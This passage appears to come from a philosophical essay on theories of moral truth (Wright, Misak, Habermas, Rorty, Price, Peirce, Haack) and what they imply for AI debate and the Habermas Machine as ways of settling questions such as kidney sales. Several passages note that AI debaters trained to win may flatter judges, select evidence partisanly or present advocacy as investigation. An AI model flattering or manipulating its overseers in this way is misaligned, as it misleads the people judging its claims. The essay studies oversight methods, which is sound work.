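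People who think moral truth depends on God's will, or on consequences too complex to calculate, will not accept the comparison with comedy, and neither will moral realists. Wright's argument gives realists no reason to change their minds, because he starts by assuming that undetectable wrongness makes no sense.

Another difficulty for the definition, which Edwards (1996) raises in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, is that many tests can go wrong even under ideal conditions. For example, a well-run survey of kidney sellers might by chance pick unusually contented ones. If such bad luck is always possible, some improvement may remove the warrant for even a well-founded claim, which would then not be superassertible. We could refuse to count the unlucky survey as an improvement, but if our only reason is that it points away from the truth, our explanation of truth is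 circular. Edwards revises superassertibility to allow for fallible tests.

### What cognitive command would add

Wright thinks superassertibility alone doesn't justify realism about a subject. One further requirement in *Truth and Objectivity* is "cognitive command". A subject has cognitive command if any disagreement in it, apart from those due to vagueness, must involve a cognitive fault on at least one side, such as prejudice, confused reasoning or ignorance of a relevant fact. Humor lacks cognitive command, because two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either having made a mistake.

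Wright explains the idea with cameras. If two photographs of one scene are incompatible, at least one camera was faulty or misused. A realist who thinks that moral beliefs represent independent facts has to say the same about moral disagreement. Wright accepts that many moral disputes involve errors of this kind, but the realist has to show that all of them must. Wright doubts that anyone could show this for disputes over mercy killing or the moral status of animals. He would still allow one side to accuse the other of a moral failing.

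His second test concerns what moral facts explain. The ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. An obligation seems to affect the world only through people who recognise it. If kidney sales are wrong, that might help explain why some sellers protest, but only because they think someone has wronged them.

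If the kidney question had cognitive command and two judges reached opposite verdicts after reading the same debate, at least one of them would have made a cognitive error, which an experimenter could look for. If the question lacks cognitive command, both judges may have reasoned competently from everything they read, and better training might never bring them to agree.

Wright (1994) reports in *Realism, Pure and Simple* that the philosopher Timothy Williamson considered the requirement too easy to meet, since every subject with true and false statements would satisfy it. Williamson also argued that superassertibility could serve as truth only in very limited areas. The charge of triviality has some force if moral truth is lasting warrant. Two people with the same evidence who disagree about kidney sales seem to disagree about what that evidence supports, so one of them has apparently misread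 it. The charge is weaker if they have had different experiences and neither can add the other's to their own.

### Is this a second-rate kind of truth?

*Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak, 2026) rejects the idea that truth is one thing in chemistry and another in ethics. Suppose a claim about arsenic is true because it corresponds to objects, while a claim about kidney sales is true because it would stay warranted however much inquiry improved. A critic will then say that only the first is really true, and that the second has only the best available substitute for truth. Misak thinks Wright can't avoid this challenge once he allows correspondence as the standard for some subjects.

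Wright could answer that nobody thinks parallel lines have the same direction in a second-rate sense of "same". But he gives the critic some support in *Truth in Ethics*, where he says that moral truth lacks the value people attach to discovering how the world is, and that the reason to seek it is that it leads to better conduct.

Misak's solution is to use a single concept of truth, indefeasible belief, for every subject and let the methods of inquiry vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote in 2000 that if people could no longer improve on a belief, there would be no point in refusing to call it true. So she objects to lasting warrant only when it is combined with the view that other subjects have something better.

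### A model of the kidney claim

A small model makes the definition easier to apply. Let p be the claim that it is wrong to let people sell a kidney, and not-p its denial. The model has five states of information, each an improvement on the one before. The findings are invented, and the entries about warrant are stipulated.

| State | Information added | Warrant for p? | Warrant for not-p? |
|---|---|---|---|
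| s₀ | General knowledge about surgery and poverty | No | No |
| s₁ | Interviews with sellers in an illegal market, most of them ill and still in debt | Yes | No |
| s₂ | A two-year study of a legal scheme whose sellers report good health and no regret | No | No |
| s₃ | Evidence that brokers chose whom the study interviewed, and a longer follow-up in which lenders had pressed debtors to sell | Yes | No |
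| s₄ | Results from a scheme without brokers, in which lenders applied the same pressure | Yes | No |

Suppose p also stays warranted in any states after s₄. Then p is superassertible, because its warrant lasts from s₃ onwards. The warrant in s₁ did not last, but a person in s₁ and a person in s₃ would each be right to say that their information supports p. Neither could tell from that alone whether the support would last.

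Suppose that in the last row the scheme without brokers instead protects sellers from lenders, and the remaining arguments about exploitation are so evenly balanced that neither p nor not-p has warrant in s₄ or any later state. Neither claim is then superassertible. Misak describes a moral question that may be like this. She has $1,000 to give away, and doubts that there is a truth about whether it should go to Oxfam, the local food bank or Doctors Without Borders. She still thinks it true that giving it to one of the three would be right and giving it to a white supremacist organisation would be wrong.

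The changed model is a problem for anyone who equates truth with superassertibility. Neither "kidney sales are wrong" nor its negation is superassertible in that model, so the equation implies that neither is true. But by Wright's principle, if "kidney sales are wrong" is not true, then kidney sales are not wrong, which makes the negation true. A defender of the equation therefore can't say that neither claim is true. Wright, more cautiously, thinks people aren't justified in assuming bivalence when they have no guarantee that inquiry could decide a question. They can decline to assume that one of the two answers is true without claiming that neither is.

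### When both sides would survive

Could p and not-p both be superassertible? They cannot if two conditions hold:

(a) any two states have a common improvement, meaning a state that improves on both or is identical to one and improves on the other;

(b) no state gives warrant for both p and not-p.

Suppose p and not-p are both superassertible. Then there is a state s from which the warrant for p lasts, and a state t from which the warrant for not-p lasts. By (a), s and t have a common improvement u. Since s ≤ u and t ≤ u, both p and not-p have warrant in u. This contradicts (b), so p and not-p cannot both be superassertible.

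The five states in the table satisfy (a) because they form a single line, so the later of any two can serve as u. But (a) may fail if inquiry can branch. Suppose a society in s₀ can either ban or permit kidney sales. If it bans them, it passes through states a₁ and a₂, in which people grow up thinking of the body as something nobody may buy, and everything they later learn supports p. If it permits them, it passes through states b₁ and b₂, in which people come to think of selling a kidney as they think of dangerous work, and everything they learn supports not-p. Suppose also that no state combines what people learn on the two branches, because nobody can grow up in both ways.

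No state in this second model warrants both claims, so (b) still holds. But p has lasting warrant from a₁ and not-p has lasting warrant from b₁, so both are superassertible. If superassertibility were truth, kidney sales would be both wrong and not wrong. Wright's proposal therefore works only if moral inquiry has no such branches, which this model does not settle.

One could avoid the contradiction by strengthening the definition, so that lasting warrant for p must be attainable from every state:

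∀r ∈ S, ∃s ∈ S such that r ≤ s and, ∀t ∈ S, if s ≤ t then W(p, t).

This condition is equivalent to Wright's definition where any two states have a common improvement. In the branching model, neither p nor not-p meets the condition, because people in b₁ can never reach lasting warrant for p and people in a₁ can never reach it for not-p.

### What one debate samples

A debate starts from the information the judge already has, and each good argument or accurate report improves that information a little. A debate therefore follows one path through a few of the possible improvements, while superassertibility depends on all of them. Suppose there are ten considerations about kidney sales that the judge doesn't yet know, and they could come up in any combination. Her information could then be in any of 1,024 states, counting the one she starts in. A debate that introduced five of the considerations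 one at a time would pass through six of those states.

Suppose a debate ends with the judge in s₁ of the first model, where she has warrant for p but would lose it if she learned about the legal scheme. If a debater raises the scheme, the judge moves to s₂ and may well decide against p, although p is superassertible. So losing one debate does not show that a claim would fail in the end. Reaching s₃ might require a follow-up study that nobody has carried out, and the debaters can't supply its results by arguing.

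The model also leaves out local persuasion, which could change the judge's opinion while her warrant stayed the same.

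## Habermas and Rorty: agreement among all affected, or justification to an audience

Wright's definition concerns how well information supports a claim, and does not require any particular person to accept it. By contrast, the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free discussion. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty (1931–2007) also thought that people justify claims to one another, but he denied that there is an ideal discussion to aim at, or any truth beyond justification. On Habermas's view, one judge's verdict about kidney sales falls far short of the agreement that would settle the matter, whereas on Rorty's view the most anyone can say against the verdict is that a better audience might reject it.

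### The rules of discourse

Habermas began with ordinary conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that anyone who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for it. Usually nobody asks for them. When somebody does, the speakers may stop to argue about the claim, hoping to reach agreement based on reasons. Habermas called this kind of argument "discourse".

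Habermas thought discourse has rules that its participants can't consistently reject. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. They may question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to take these rights away. Speakers must also assert only what they believe, and either justify it on request or explain why they won't. If people keep to these rules, he thought, only the "unforced force of the better argument" will move them.

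To identify such rules, he looked for contradictions that arise only when someone asserts a claim. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is logically consistent, but anyone who asserts it undermines her own assertion. A committee seems to do the same if it keeps kidney sellers out of the room and then announces that it has shown by open argument that kidney sales are harmless. Misak argues against Schmitt in a similar way, but she starts from what it is to believe something. Habermas starts from what it is to argue, so Schmitt could escape his version by declining to argue.

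### A rule that everyone affected could accept

The rules of discourse settle who may speak. Habermas added a principle of universalisation, (U), to decide which moral rules a discussion should endorse. In his later wording, a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values.

Immanuel Kant asked each person to consider alone whether he could will a rule as a universal law. Habermas wanted people to put the rule to everyone else. The difference could matter a great deal for kidney sales. A surgeon who imagines himself poor may conclude that he would welcome the chance to sell. He may have missed that lenders can demand kidneys as security once kidneys have a price, and a debtor could point this out. The debtor also knows his own interests better than the surgeon does.

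The principle is hard to satisfy. Some patients who could have bought a kidney die under a ban, while some debtors in a free market undergo surgery they would otherwise have refused. If the patients could not accept the ban and the debtors could not accept the market, neither rule is valid, and people must look for another rule or settle for a compromise. Habermas accepted compromise for political decisions where people share no common interest, but it isn't the moral agreement that (U) describes.

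Habermas never managed to justify (U). He first hoped to derive it from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm. Almost nobody thinks the derivation works, and he came to present (U) as a hypothesis about the moral point of view. A utilitarian, who judges rules by their total effect on well-being, could reject (U) without breaking any rule of discourse. She could let everyone speak, answer every question honestly, and still argue that a ban is right although some patients can't accept it.

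A discussion of a rule can't include everyone the rule affects, so Habermas let participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. But if two people may stand in for everyone else, including those not yet born, their conversation has little advantage over one careful person's reflection. AI debaters could speak for kidney sellers in the same way, but the reason to include real sellers was that other people may imagine their lives badly.

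Habermas also separated moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what sort of life is good for a person or a community. This distinction would make it a moral question whether lenders exploit debtors, and an ethical question whether selling an organ shows disrespect for one's own body. Communities could answer the ethical question differently. Critics including Putnam thought Habermas could not keep the two kinds of question apart. Deciding whether a sale serves a seller's interests is hard without some idea of what is good for him, so a judge of a debate about kidney sales would probably have to answer both kinds.

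### Why rightness is not like truth

In the early 1970s Habermas explained both factual truth and moral rightness as what people would agree on under ideal conditions. By 1999, in the essay "Rightness versus Truth", he had given up that account for facts. Even an ideal discussion might endorse a false factual statement, because the world does not depend on what people agree on. He kept the account for morals. On this view, a norm's rightness consists in the acceptance it would receive from everyone affected under ideal conditions, and the norm does not also have to match some further fact.

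A careful discussion could conclude that kidney sellers live as long as other people and still be wrong, because sellers may have illnesses that doctors have not yet detected. According to Habermas, no similar hidden fact could make a rule about sales wrong if everyone affected would accept it under ideal conditions. He thought moral learning depends instead on resistance from other people, who protest when a rule ignores them. An actual agreement on the rule could still depend on the mistake about how long sellers live, so correcting that mistake would be a reason to discuss the rule again.

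Peirce applied one account of truth to both facts and morals, so a belief about longevity or about kidney sales is true if it is indefeasible. The later Habermas is closer than Peirce to realism about facts and to constructivism about morals. He describes the conditions of discussion in advance and, like constructivists, thinks a rule is right because people would accept it under the right conditions, whereas Peirce and Misak treat acceptance as at most evidence that the rule is right. But some constructivists imagine people choosing rules without knowing their own position, while Habermas wants real people who know their interests to do the discussing.

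Habermas still described rightness as analogous to truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he did not say what the analogy consists in. He also has to explain how a dissenter could be mistaken. The philosopher Christopher McMahon points out that if validity requires everyone's actual agreement, a norm stops being valid as soon as one person rejects it, and nobody can then criticise that person for being wrong. Habermas can reply that validity depends on the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions. He can then say that a broker who opposes a ban only to protect his commission is mistaken, but no actual vote or verdict can establish that a norm is valid.

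### Why a debater acts strategically

Habermas distinguished strategic action, in which a person tries to influence others to get a result she wants, from communicative action, in which people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding that each accepts for reasons. A broker describing kidney surgery to a debtor is acting strategically if he chooses whatever facts will get a signature, even if every fact is true. He is acting communicatively if he would correct himself when someone showed him a mistake, even if doing so lost him the sale.

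Habermas tended to assume that strategic agents are selfish and cooperate only when it suits them. His critics reply that a person can act strategically for the sake of others and can cooperate reliably. He also claimed that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, since a manipulator succeeds only because listeners think he is giving reasons in the ordinary way. Most commentators think his argument for this claim fails, although some find the distinction between the two kinds of speech useful.

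An AI debater trained to win acts strategically in Habermas's sense, because a statement's truth affects its training only by affecting the verdict. The debater will learn to make true statements if they win more often, or to flatter the judge if the judge rewards flattery. This is so whether or not the debater has intentions like a person's, because the claim is about what the training selects for.

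The judge, unlike the debaters, may be trying to understand the question, and she may change her mind because of a good reason. She also knows that the debaters want to win, whereas a manipulator usually hides his aim. Habermas came to regard argument in court as a special kind of discourse, despite the parties' motives. But a debater assigned to defend kidney sales breaks the rule of sincerity if it asserts what it does not believe, assuming it has beliefs. And whatever the debaters' motives, a verdict shows only that one judge accepted an answer, while (U) requires that everyone affected, including patients and sellers, could accept the rule.

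### Rorty's case against truth as a goal

Rorty thought that appealing to ideal agreement or to truth added nothing to the work of justifying beliefs. In "Is Truth a Goal of Enquiry?" (1995), he argued that truth can't be a goal of inquiry, because nobody can work towards something that they could not recognise on reaching it. Someone who wants to know whether kidney sales are wrong can collect evidence and answer other people's objections. If a friend tells her to make sure that her belief is true as well as justified, she can only do more of the same. She may answer every objection raised so far, but she will never be able to recognise that her belief is true.

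Rorty was content for people to keep using the word "true". They use it to endorse what someone has said, and also to give a warning. Someone who says that a belief is justified but may not be true is warning that a later audience, better informed or more imaginative, may find an objection nobody has thought of yet. Many audiences once found the arguments for slavery convincing. Rorty can explain why those audiences should have been less confident without supposing that their beliefs failed to match a moral fact, or that inquiry has an end.

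Misak holds that people who call a belief true commit themselves to the claim that it will last. Rorty thought this was more than anyone could promise. He argued that someone can justify a belief to the audiences she knows, and can offer to meet new ones, but has no idea what all possible audiences would be like.

Without a final audience, Rorty needed another way to say what makes one audience better than another. In a 1993 paper on Putnam, he wrote that an ideal community could only be people like us as we would like to be, by which he meant tolerant liberals who are always willing to hear the other side. He accepted the consequences in "Universality and Truth" (2000), where he described how teachers like him try to change the views of students from fundamentalist families. He admitted that the parents had reason to see this as an attempt to discredit them. He did not claim to be arguing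 from neutral ground, but he thought the students were better off.

On Rorty's view, a debate about kidney sales can only be persuasion, better or worse by our present standards. He could still prefer a judge who had listened to sellers over one who had read only brokers' reports, because he belonged to a culture that values hearing from people who suffer. He could object to a debater's trick because it would not work on an audience he respected more, and he could want another debate before a different judge. But he could not say that any of these precautions brings a verdict closer to the moral truth.

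Rorty's premise that we can aim only at a goal we could recognise reaching is too strong. A man who plants an oak wood for his great-grandchildren aims at something he will not live to see. He needs some evidence that he is going about it the right way, but he doesn't need to be able to recognise success. Rorty's better argument is that wanting the truth never leads anyone to act differently than wanting justification would. If so, the goal of truth adds nothing to the goal of justification, whether or not anyone could recognise reaching the truth.

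### Where Habermas and Rorty disagree

Habermas replied in "Richard Rorty's Pragmatic Turn" (2000) that people need more than justification when they act. Someone who steps onto a bridge relies on it to hold, not just on being able to justify to engineers her belief that it will. If the bridge starts to give way, she will doubt that belief and may go back to arguing about it. Rorty could answer that relying on a bridge is just firmly believing that it will hold. Either way, the example doesn't help Habermas much with ethics, because he had come to think that there is no independent world for moral norms to fit.

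He also objected that Rorty could not distinguish convincing people from merely talking them round. Rorty thought the difference was a matter of degree. At one extreme, speakers want only to win others over, and will use dishonest tactics if those work. At the other, they are curious and hope to learn something. This is close to the contrast between strategic and communicative action. But Rorty did not think that language or reason requires anyone to prefer the curious kind of conversation.

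If the organisers of a debate about kidney sales refuse to hear from sellers, Habermas would say that they have gone against something they accepted by arguing at all. Rorty would say that they have behaved in a way that liberals dislike. Since the derivation of (U) fails, Rorty has a stronger case that people can argue without aiming at rules that all could accept. Habermas has a stronger case on the simpler rules, because people who silence critics and present their verdict as having stood up to criticism are misdescribing what happened, whether or not they are liberals.

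### Price's third norm

Knowles (2026) points out in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* that the Australian philosopher Huw Price shares many of Rorty's commitments. But Price thinks truth does make a difference to practice. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of his argument at a 1999 workshop with Rorty, and he published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction".

Price lists three norms that speakers might hold one another to:

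1. Sincerity: it is wrong to assert something that you don't believe.
2. Justification: it is wrong to assert something without adequate grounds of your own for believing it.
3. Truth: if not-p, it is wrong to assert p, however sincere and well justified you are.

He then imagines a community whose members follow only the norms of sincerity and justification. Suppose one member, Ann, says that kidney sales are wrong, and another, Ben, says that they are not. Both believe what they say, and both have good grounds for it because they have had different evidence, so nobody in the community can criticise either of them. They can notice that they differ, as two people notice that they have ordered different meals, but neither concludes that one of them is mistaken.

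If Ann and Ben also hold each other to the norm of truth, each will think the other has got something wrong, and so will have a reason to object and to look for whatever the other has missed. This is the friction in Price's title. It is convenient because it gets people to argue about their differences, which often benefits them.

Rorty might reply that he never meant justification by a person's own standards. The people Ben is speaking to can criticise him for failing to justify his claim to them, without mentioning truth. This reply works when Ann and Ben share an audience. But suppose Ann has justified her claim to an audience made up mostly of doctors who treat sellers, and Ben has justified his to an audience made up mostly of patients. Ann can still say that a better audience would reject Ben's claim. If she means this as a criticism of what Ben says today, and not as a forecast, she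 is holding him to a standard beyond sincerity and justification, which is the third norm.

Price's argument therefore answers Rorty's claim that the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to what people do. But Rorty could accept Price's norm as a useful habit and still deny that inquiry has a destination. Price explains what people gain from treating disagreement as a mistake, and they could gain it even on questions where neither side is mistaken. His norm is weaker in this respect than Wright's cognitive command, which requires that someone really be at fault. So Ann and Ben have a reason to hold a debate, but Price doesn't assure them that their question has an answer.

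*Truth's dialectical role* (2024) also defends a connection between truth and dialogue, but its account differs from Price's. It holds that calling a claim true acknowledges the speaker's communicative authority, and denying that the claim is true refuses that acknowledgement. Price used his argument against deflationism, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing of substance to the claim itself. The 2024 account does not support rejecting deflationism, so the role of truth in argument may not require as substantial a notion of truth as Price thought.

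### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" drafts a statement that the members of a group can endorse. Unlike an AI debater, the system mediates between people instead of arguing for a side.

In a typical session, about five people each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and another model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the participants the top drafts. The participants ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements, which they also ranked. Both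 models were versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already small and dated in 2024.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform. In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so we cannot tell from this result how a professional would have done.

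Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they just liked whatever they saw last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people, in which some of the new statements came from a system that had not seen the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms above those that did not.

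People's own positions moved too. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People reported moving closer to the group's opinion in about 30 per cent of rounds, but most of the time they said their view had not changed. Agreement did not increase among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

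The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Still, majorities grew more often than minorities did.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused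 the shifts, but they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The assembly also had no fact-finding stage or expert witnesses.

### Endorsing a statement and accepting a norm

Endorsing a group statement may not be the kind of agreement Habermas had in mind, because someone can endorse one without changing her view of the question. For example, people who disagree about kidney sales might all endorse the statement "Nobody should force another person to sell, and we differ about whether willing sellers should be free to do so." Tessler and colleagues recognise that endorsement may mean only that people think the process was fair and the disagreement is now clear. The changes in people's positions are better evidence of agreement in Habermas's sense, but they don't show whether people moved because of a good reason.

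The participants also wrote to the machine in private and never met. This protected them from social pressure, but they could not ask one another to justify their claims, which is central to Habermas's idea of discourse. The people who worked without a mediator only read and rated opinions, so the experiment did not compare mediation with a real discussion either.

The machine, like a debater, produces whatever its training rewarded, in this case statements that people will endorse. Habermas's distinction also applies to it, even though its goal is agreement. A statement that avoids the dispute can win as much support as a reason that resolves it. The machine does not check facts, so if the participants are all wrong about the risks of surgery, its statement may be wrong too.

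*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, because Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discourse and did not think deliberation should be organised to produce it. That reading is hard to reconcile with Habermas's definition of discourse as speech that aims at a reasoned consensus. But Volpe's conclusion can stand without it, since people who aim to convince one another are doing something different from a system that searches for acceptable wording. The survey also describes Palomo Hernández's objection that choosing the training data, what to maximise and how to combine rankings builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

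Spang and Coeckelbergh point out in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* that the machine gives every participant's predicted ranking equal weight. In a group discussing kidney sales, a debtor who might lose an organ would count as much as someone with a passing interest in the subject. Equal weight is a reasonable standard of political fairness, but (U) is met only if the debtor could accept what the rule would do to him, and four satisfied participants can't make up for his refusal.

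Later work has focused on making such systems more useful. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take participants so much time. For Habermas, this would replace a person's agreement with a prediction of it. People also may not want machines involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that study participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical about AI.

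A follow-up essay by Tessler and others, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), considers how the method might work for much larger groups. It begins with a dispute over how the United States allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the system was unfair to some groups of patients. Public consultations invited everyone affected to take part, and many rounds of comment led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took twenty years. The consultations were closer to what Habermas described than any of the experiments were, because patients who would live under the formula helped to write it.

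With a thousand participants, nobody could easily check whether a machine's summary was faithful to what people had written. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that AI systems could help people find mistakes by criticising or debating the summary. A debater could point to a seller's testimony that the summary had left out, and a judge could look it up. The judge would decide whether the summary was accurate, which is much easier than deciding whether the rule it supports is right.

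## Whether arguing for an assigned side can be inquiry

An AI debater assigned to defend kidney sales has its conclusion before it looks at any evidence. Peirce thought nobody could investigate a question that way. His account of truth makes debate look promising, but he rejected a very similar method in his 1878 article "Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis". He complained there that some people fancy "that hot and partisan debate is the way to investigate", and called this the theory of "our atrocious legal procedure". He held that knowledge can be furthered only by a real desire for it.

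### Peirce's objection

The remark comes just after three rules for testing a hypothesis. The investigator should pose the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it. She should not test it only on the kinds of prediction where she knows it will do well, and she should record its failures as well as its successes. Peirce also gave an example of what happens when people choose their evidence freely. A logician mocked scholars who found sun myths everywhere by writing a little book "proving" that Napoleon was a sun myth, and came up with a remarkable number of resemblances.

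A debater with an assigned side will choose its evidence in much the same way. If it defends kidney sales, it will cite the schemes in which sellers did well and leave out the rest. Its opponent will report the failures, so the judge may hear about both, but two biased selections are not a fair sample. If one debater describes the happiest seller on record and the other describes the most miserable, the judge learns little about the usual case. Each can object that the other's example is unusual, but neither has a reason to mention a fact that hurts both sides, or to say that the question is badly posed.

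Peirce claimed in the article that logic proves beyond dispute that partisan debate fails, but he left out the proof and told readers they were free to disagree until he gave it. His later writing on doubt supplies part of an argument. In 1905 he asked whether anyone would call it doubting "to write down on a piece of paper that you doubt". Misak explains that he dismissed such doubts as "paper" doubts because genuine doubt needs a cause, usually a surprising experience. Genuine doubt makes a person look for evidence until the doubt is gone. An instruction to argue against kidney sales is no more a reason for doubt than a sentence on a piece of paper, and it gives the debater no reason to stop when the evidence is sufficient.

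Peirce also wrote about "sham reasoning", in which someone makes a case for a conclusion fixed in advance. He predicted that if it became common, people would come to regard reasoning as "mainly decorative". Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry* quotes the philosopher Susan Haack's example of the naturalist Philip Gosse, who made tortured efforts to reconcile the evidence for evolution with the literal truth of Genesis. A sham reasoner misleads by passing off advocacy as investigation, which a debater whose assignment is public does not do to the judge. The charge of sham reasoning fits better when a system trained to win debates gives a user its opening answer without a debate, and the user takes that answer for the result of an investigation.

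### Haack on inquiry and advocacy

Haack (2013) turns Peirce's remarks into a more careful distinction in *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law*. She defines inquiry as an attempt to discover the truth of some question. Someone inquiring into whether kidney sales are wrong aims to conclude that they are if they are, that they are not if they are not, and that the matter is more complicated if it is. A pseudo-inquirer tries to make the best possible case for a conclusion she has already chosen. Haack treats the difference as one of degree because people's motives are usually mixed. She also argues that pressure to reach a conclusion right away makes inquiry worse, even when nobody prefers a particular conclusion. A debate with a word limit and a compulsory winner puts this pressure on the judge as well.

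Advocacy can distort the evidence a court hears. Lawyers in American trials look for scientific experts who will support their client's case, and Haack points out in *Irreconcilable Differences?* that these experts are often at the margins of their field. An AI debater could likewise pick published studies that support its assigned side, and a judge who did not know the field might mistake an outlier for an ordinary result.

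Haack only partly agrees with Peirce about courts. She accepts that an adversarial process would be a poor way to answer a scientific question, but a jury has a different task. Haack (2003), in *Truth, Truths, "Truth," and "Truths" in the Law*, calls it "a very special kind of inquiry into a very special kind of proposition". The jury must decide, in a reasonably short time, whether the evidence presented establishes guilt to the required standard. Under those limits, it may make sense to give each side a strong incentive to search for evidence in its own favour. Tuzet (2013), in *Arguing on Facts*, quotes her as saying that the adversarial way "is not an inherently bad way to determine the truth in legal disputes", although in practice it works less well than it should.

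Haack objects more strongly to treating the courtroom as a model for inquiry in general, because it leads people to confuse the mutual criticism that helps science advance with rival advocates' efforts to win over a jury. They may also come to think that every question has two sides and that nobody can really know the answer. In *"Scientific Inference" vs. "Legal Reasoning"?*, Haack (2019) attributes the difference between science and law to their purposes. Scientists want to find out how the world is, however long that takes, while a legal system has to decide what to do, so it limits both the time for bringing a case and the introduction of new evidence.

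The kidney question belongs partly to each side of this contrast. It is about what the law should allow, and a legislature may need an answer this year. But on the end-of-inquiry account, meeting a deadline does not make the answer true. Haack's work on courts does not settle the matter, because she declined to say there whether moral claims can be true or false.

A judge who decides which debater made the better case does roughly what a jury does. Her verdict concerns the evidence she heard, and it can be reasonable even if evidence that nobody produced would overturn it. Tuzet borrows an example of this from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. In Dostoevsky's novel, a jury convicts Dmitri Karamazov of killing his father on a good deal of evidence, and the judge must then sentence him. The sentence is lawful, but the jury was wrong, because Dmitri did not kill his father.

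### Replies from the judge's side

Tuzet thinks that critics of adversarial trials focus too much on the lawyers. The lawyers want to win, but the judge ought to want a just decision, which normally requires a true account of what happened. He also finds Haack's comparison unfair because she compares science at its best with courts as they are. Haack does acknowledge that scientists cut corners and deceive themselves. But even if her comparison is unfair, a lawyer who argues for one side is doing the job properly and a scientist who does so is not.

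His point about the judge is more useful for AI debate. Perhaps the inquirer is the whole arrangement, made up of the debaters, the judge and anyone who later challenges the verdict. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a scoring system that shows how its parts can have different aims. Human debaters argued for randomly assigned answers to questions about a short story that the judge had not read. The judge finished by giving each answer a probability. If *p* is the probability she gave to a debater's own answer, that debater's score was log₂ *p*. If *p*\* is the probability she gave to the correct answer, and she had chosen to continue the debate *t* times, her own score was:

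log₂ *p*\* − 0.05*t*

Suppose the judge continues the debate twice and then gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent. The debater defending that answer scores about −0.32 whether or not it is correct. The judge scores about −0.42 if it is correct and −2.42 if it is not. She does best on average by reporting the probabilities she believes, so the scoring rewards her for accuracy and the debaters for partisanship.

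This solution depends on an answer key. Without one, nobody could calculate the judge's score for a debate about kidney sales, so the scoring could not give her a reason to seek the truth, and she would have to want it already.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had a similar division of roles in mind in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even about that side, and that he should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest. This counts against assigned sides. But Mill also wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and thought the clash of opinions benefits the calmer and more disinterested bystander, who in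 a debate is the judge, rather than the partisans.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have given a psychological reason to expect this. In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), they proposed that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. When people produce arguments, they look for reasons on their own side and are easily satisfied with them. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in "The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" (2016). They asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

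If Mercier and Sperber are right, Peirce was too quick to dismiss "bias and counter-bias". Biased people can divide the work of finding arguments, as long as someone else evaluates what they find. But logic problems have answers that a person can recognise as correct once someone explains them, and the kidney question may not have such an answer. Also, the theory describes how people argue with each other, so it doesn't show that a human judge will be demanding enough towards an AI system that has had much practice at persuading judges.

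### Two kinds of court

In an adversarial court, the parties gather the evidence and the judge acts mainly as a referee, while in an inquisitorial court the judge takes charge of gathering it. Tuzet argues that fallibilism favours the adversarial kind. Since anyone can be mistaken, he says, the best way to decide about a claim is to set different opinions about it against one another. He admits that the two systems' error rates are practically impossible to measure, and calls his view "a fair guess".

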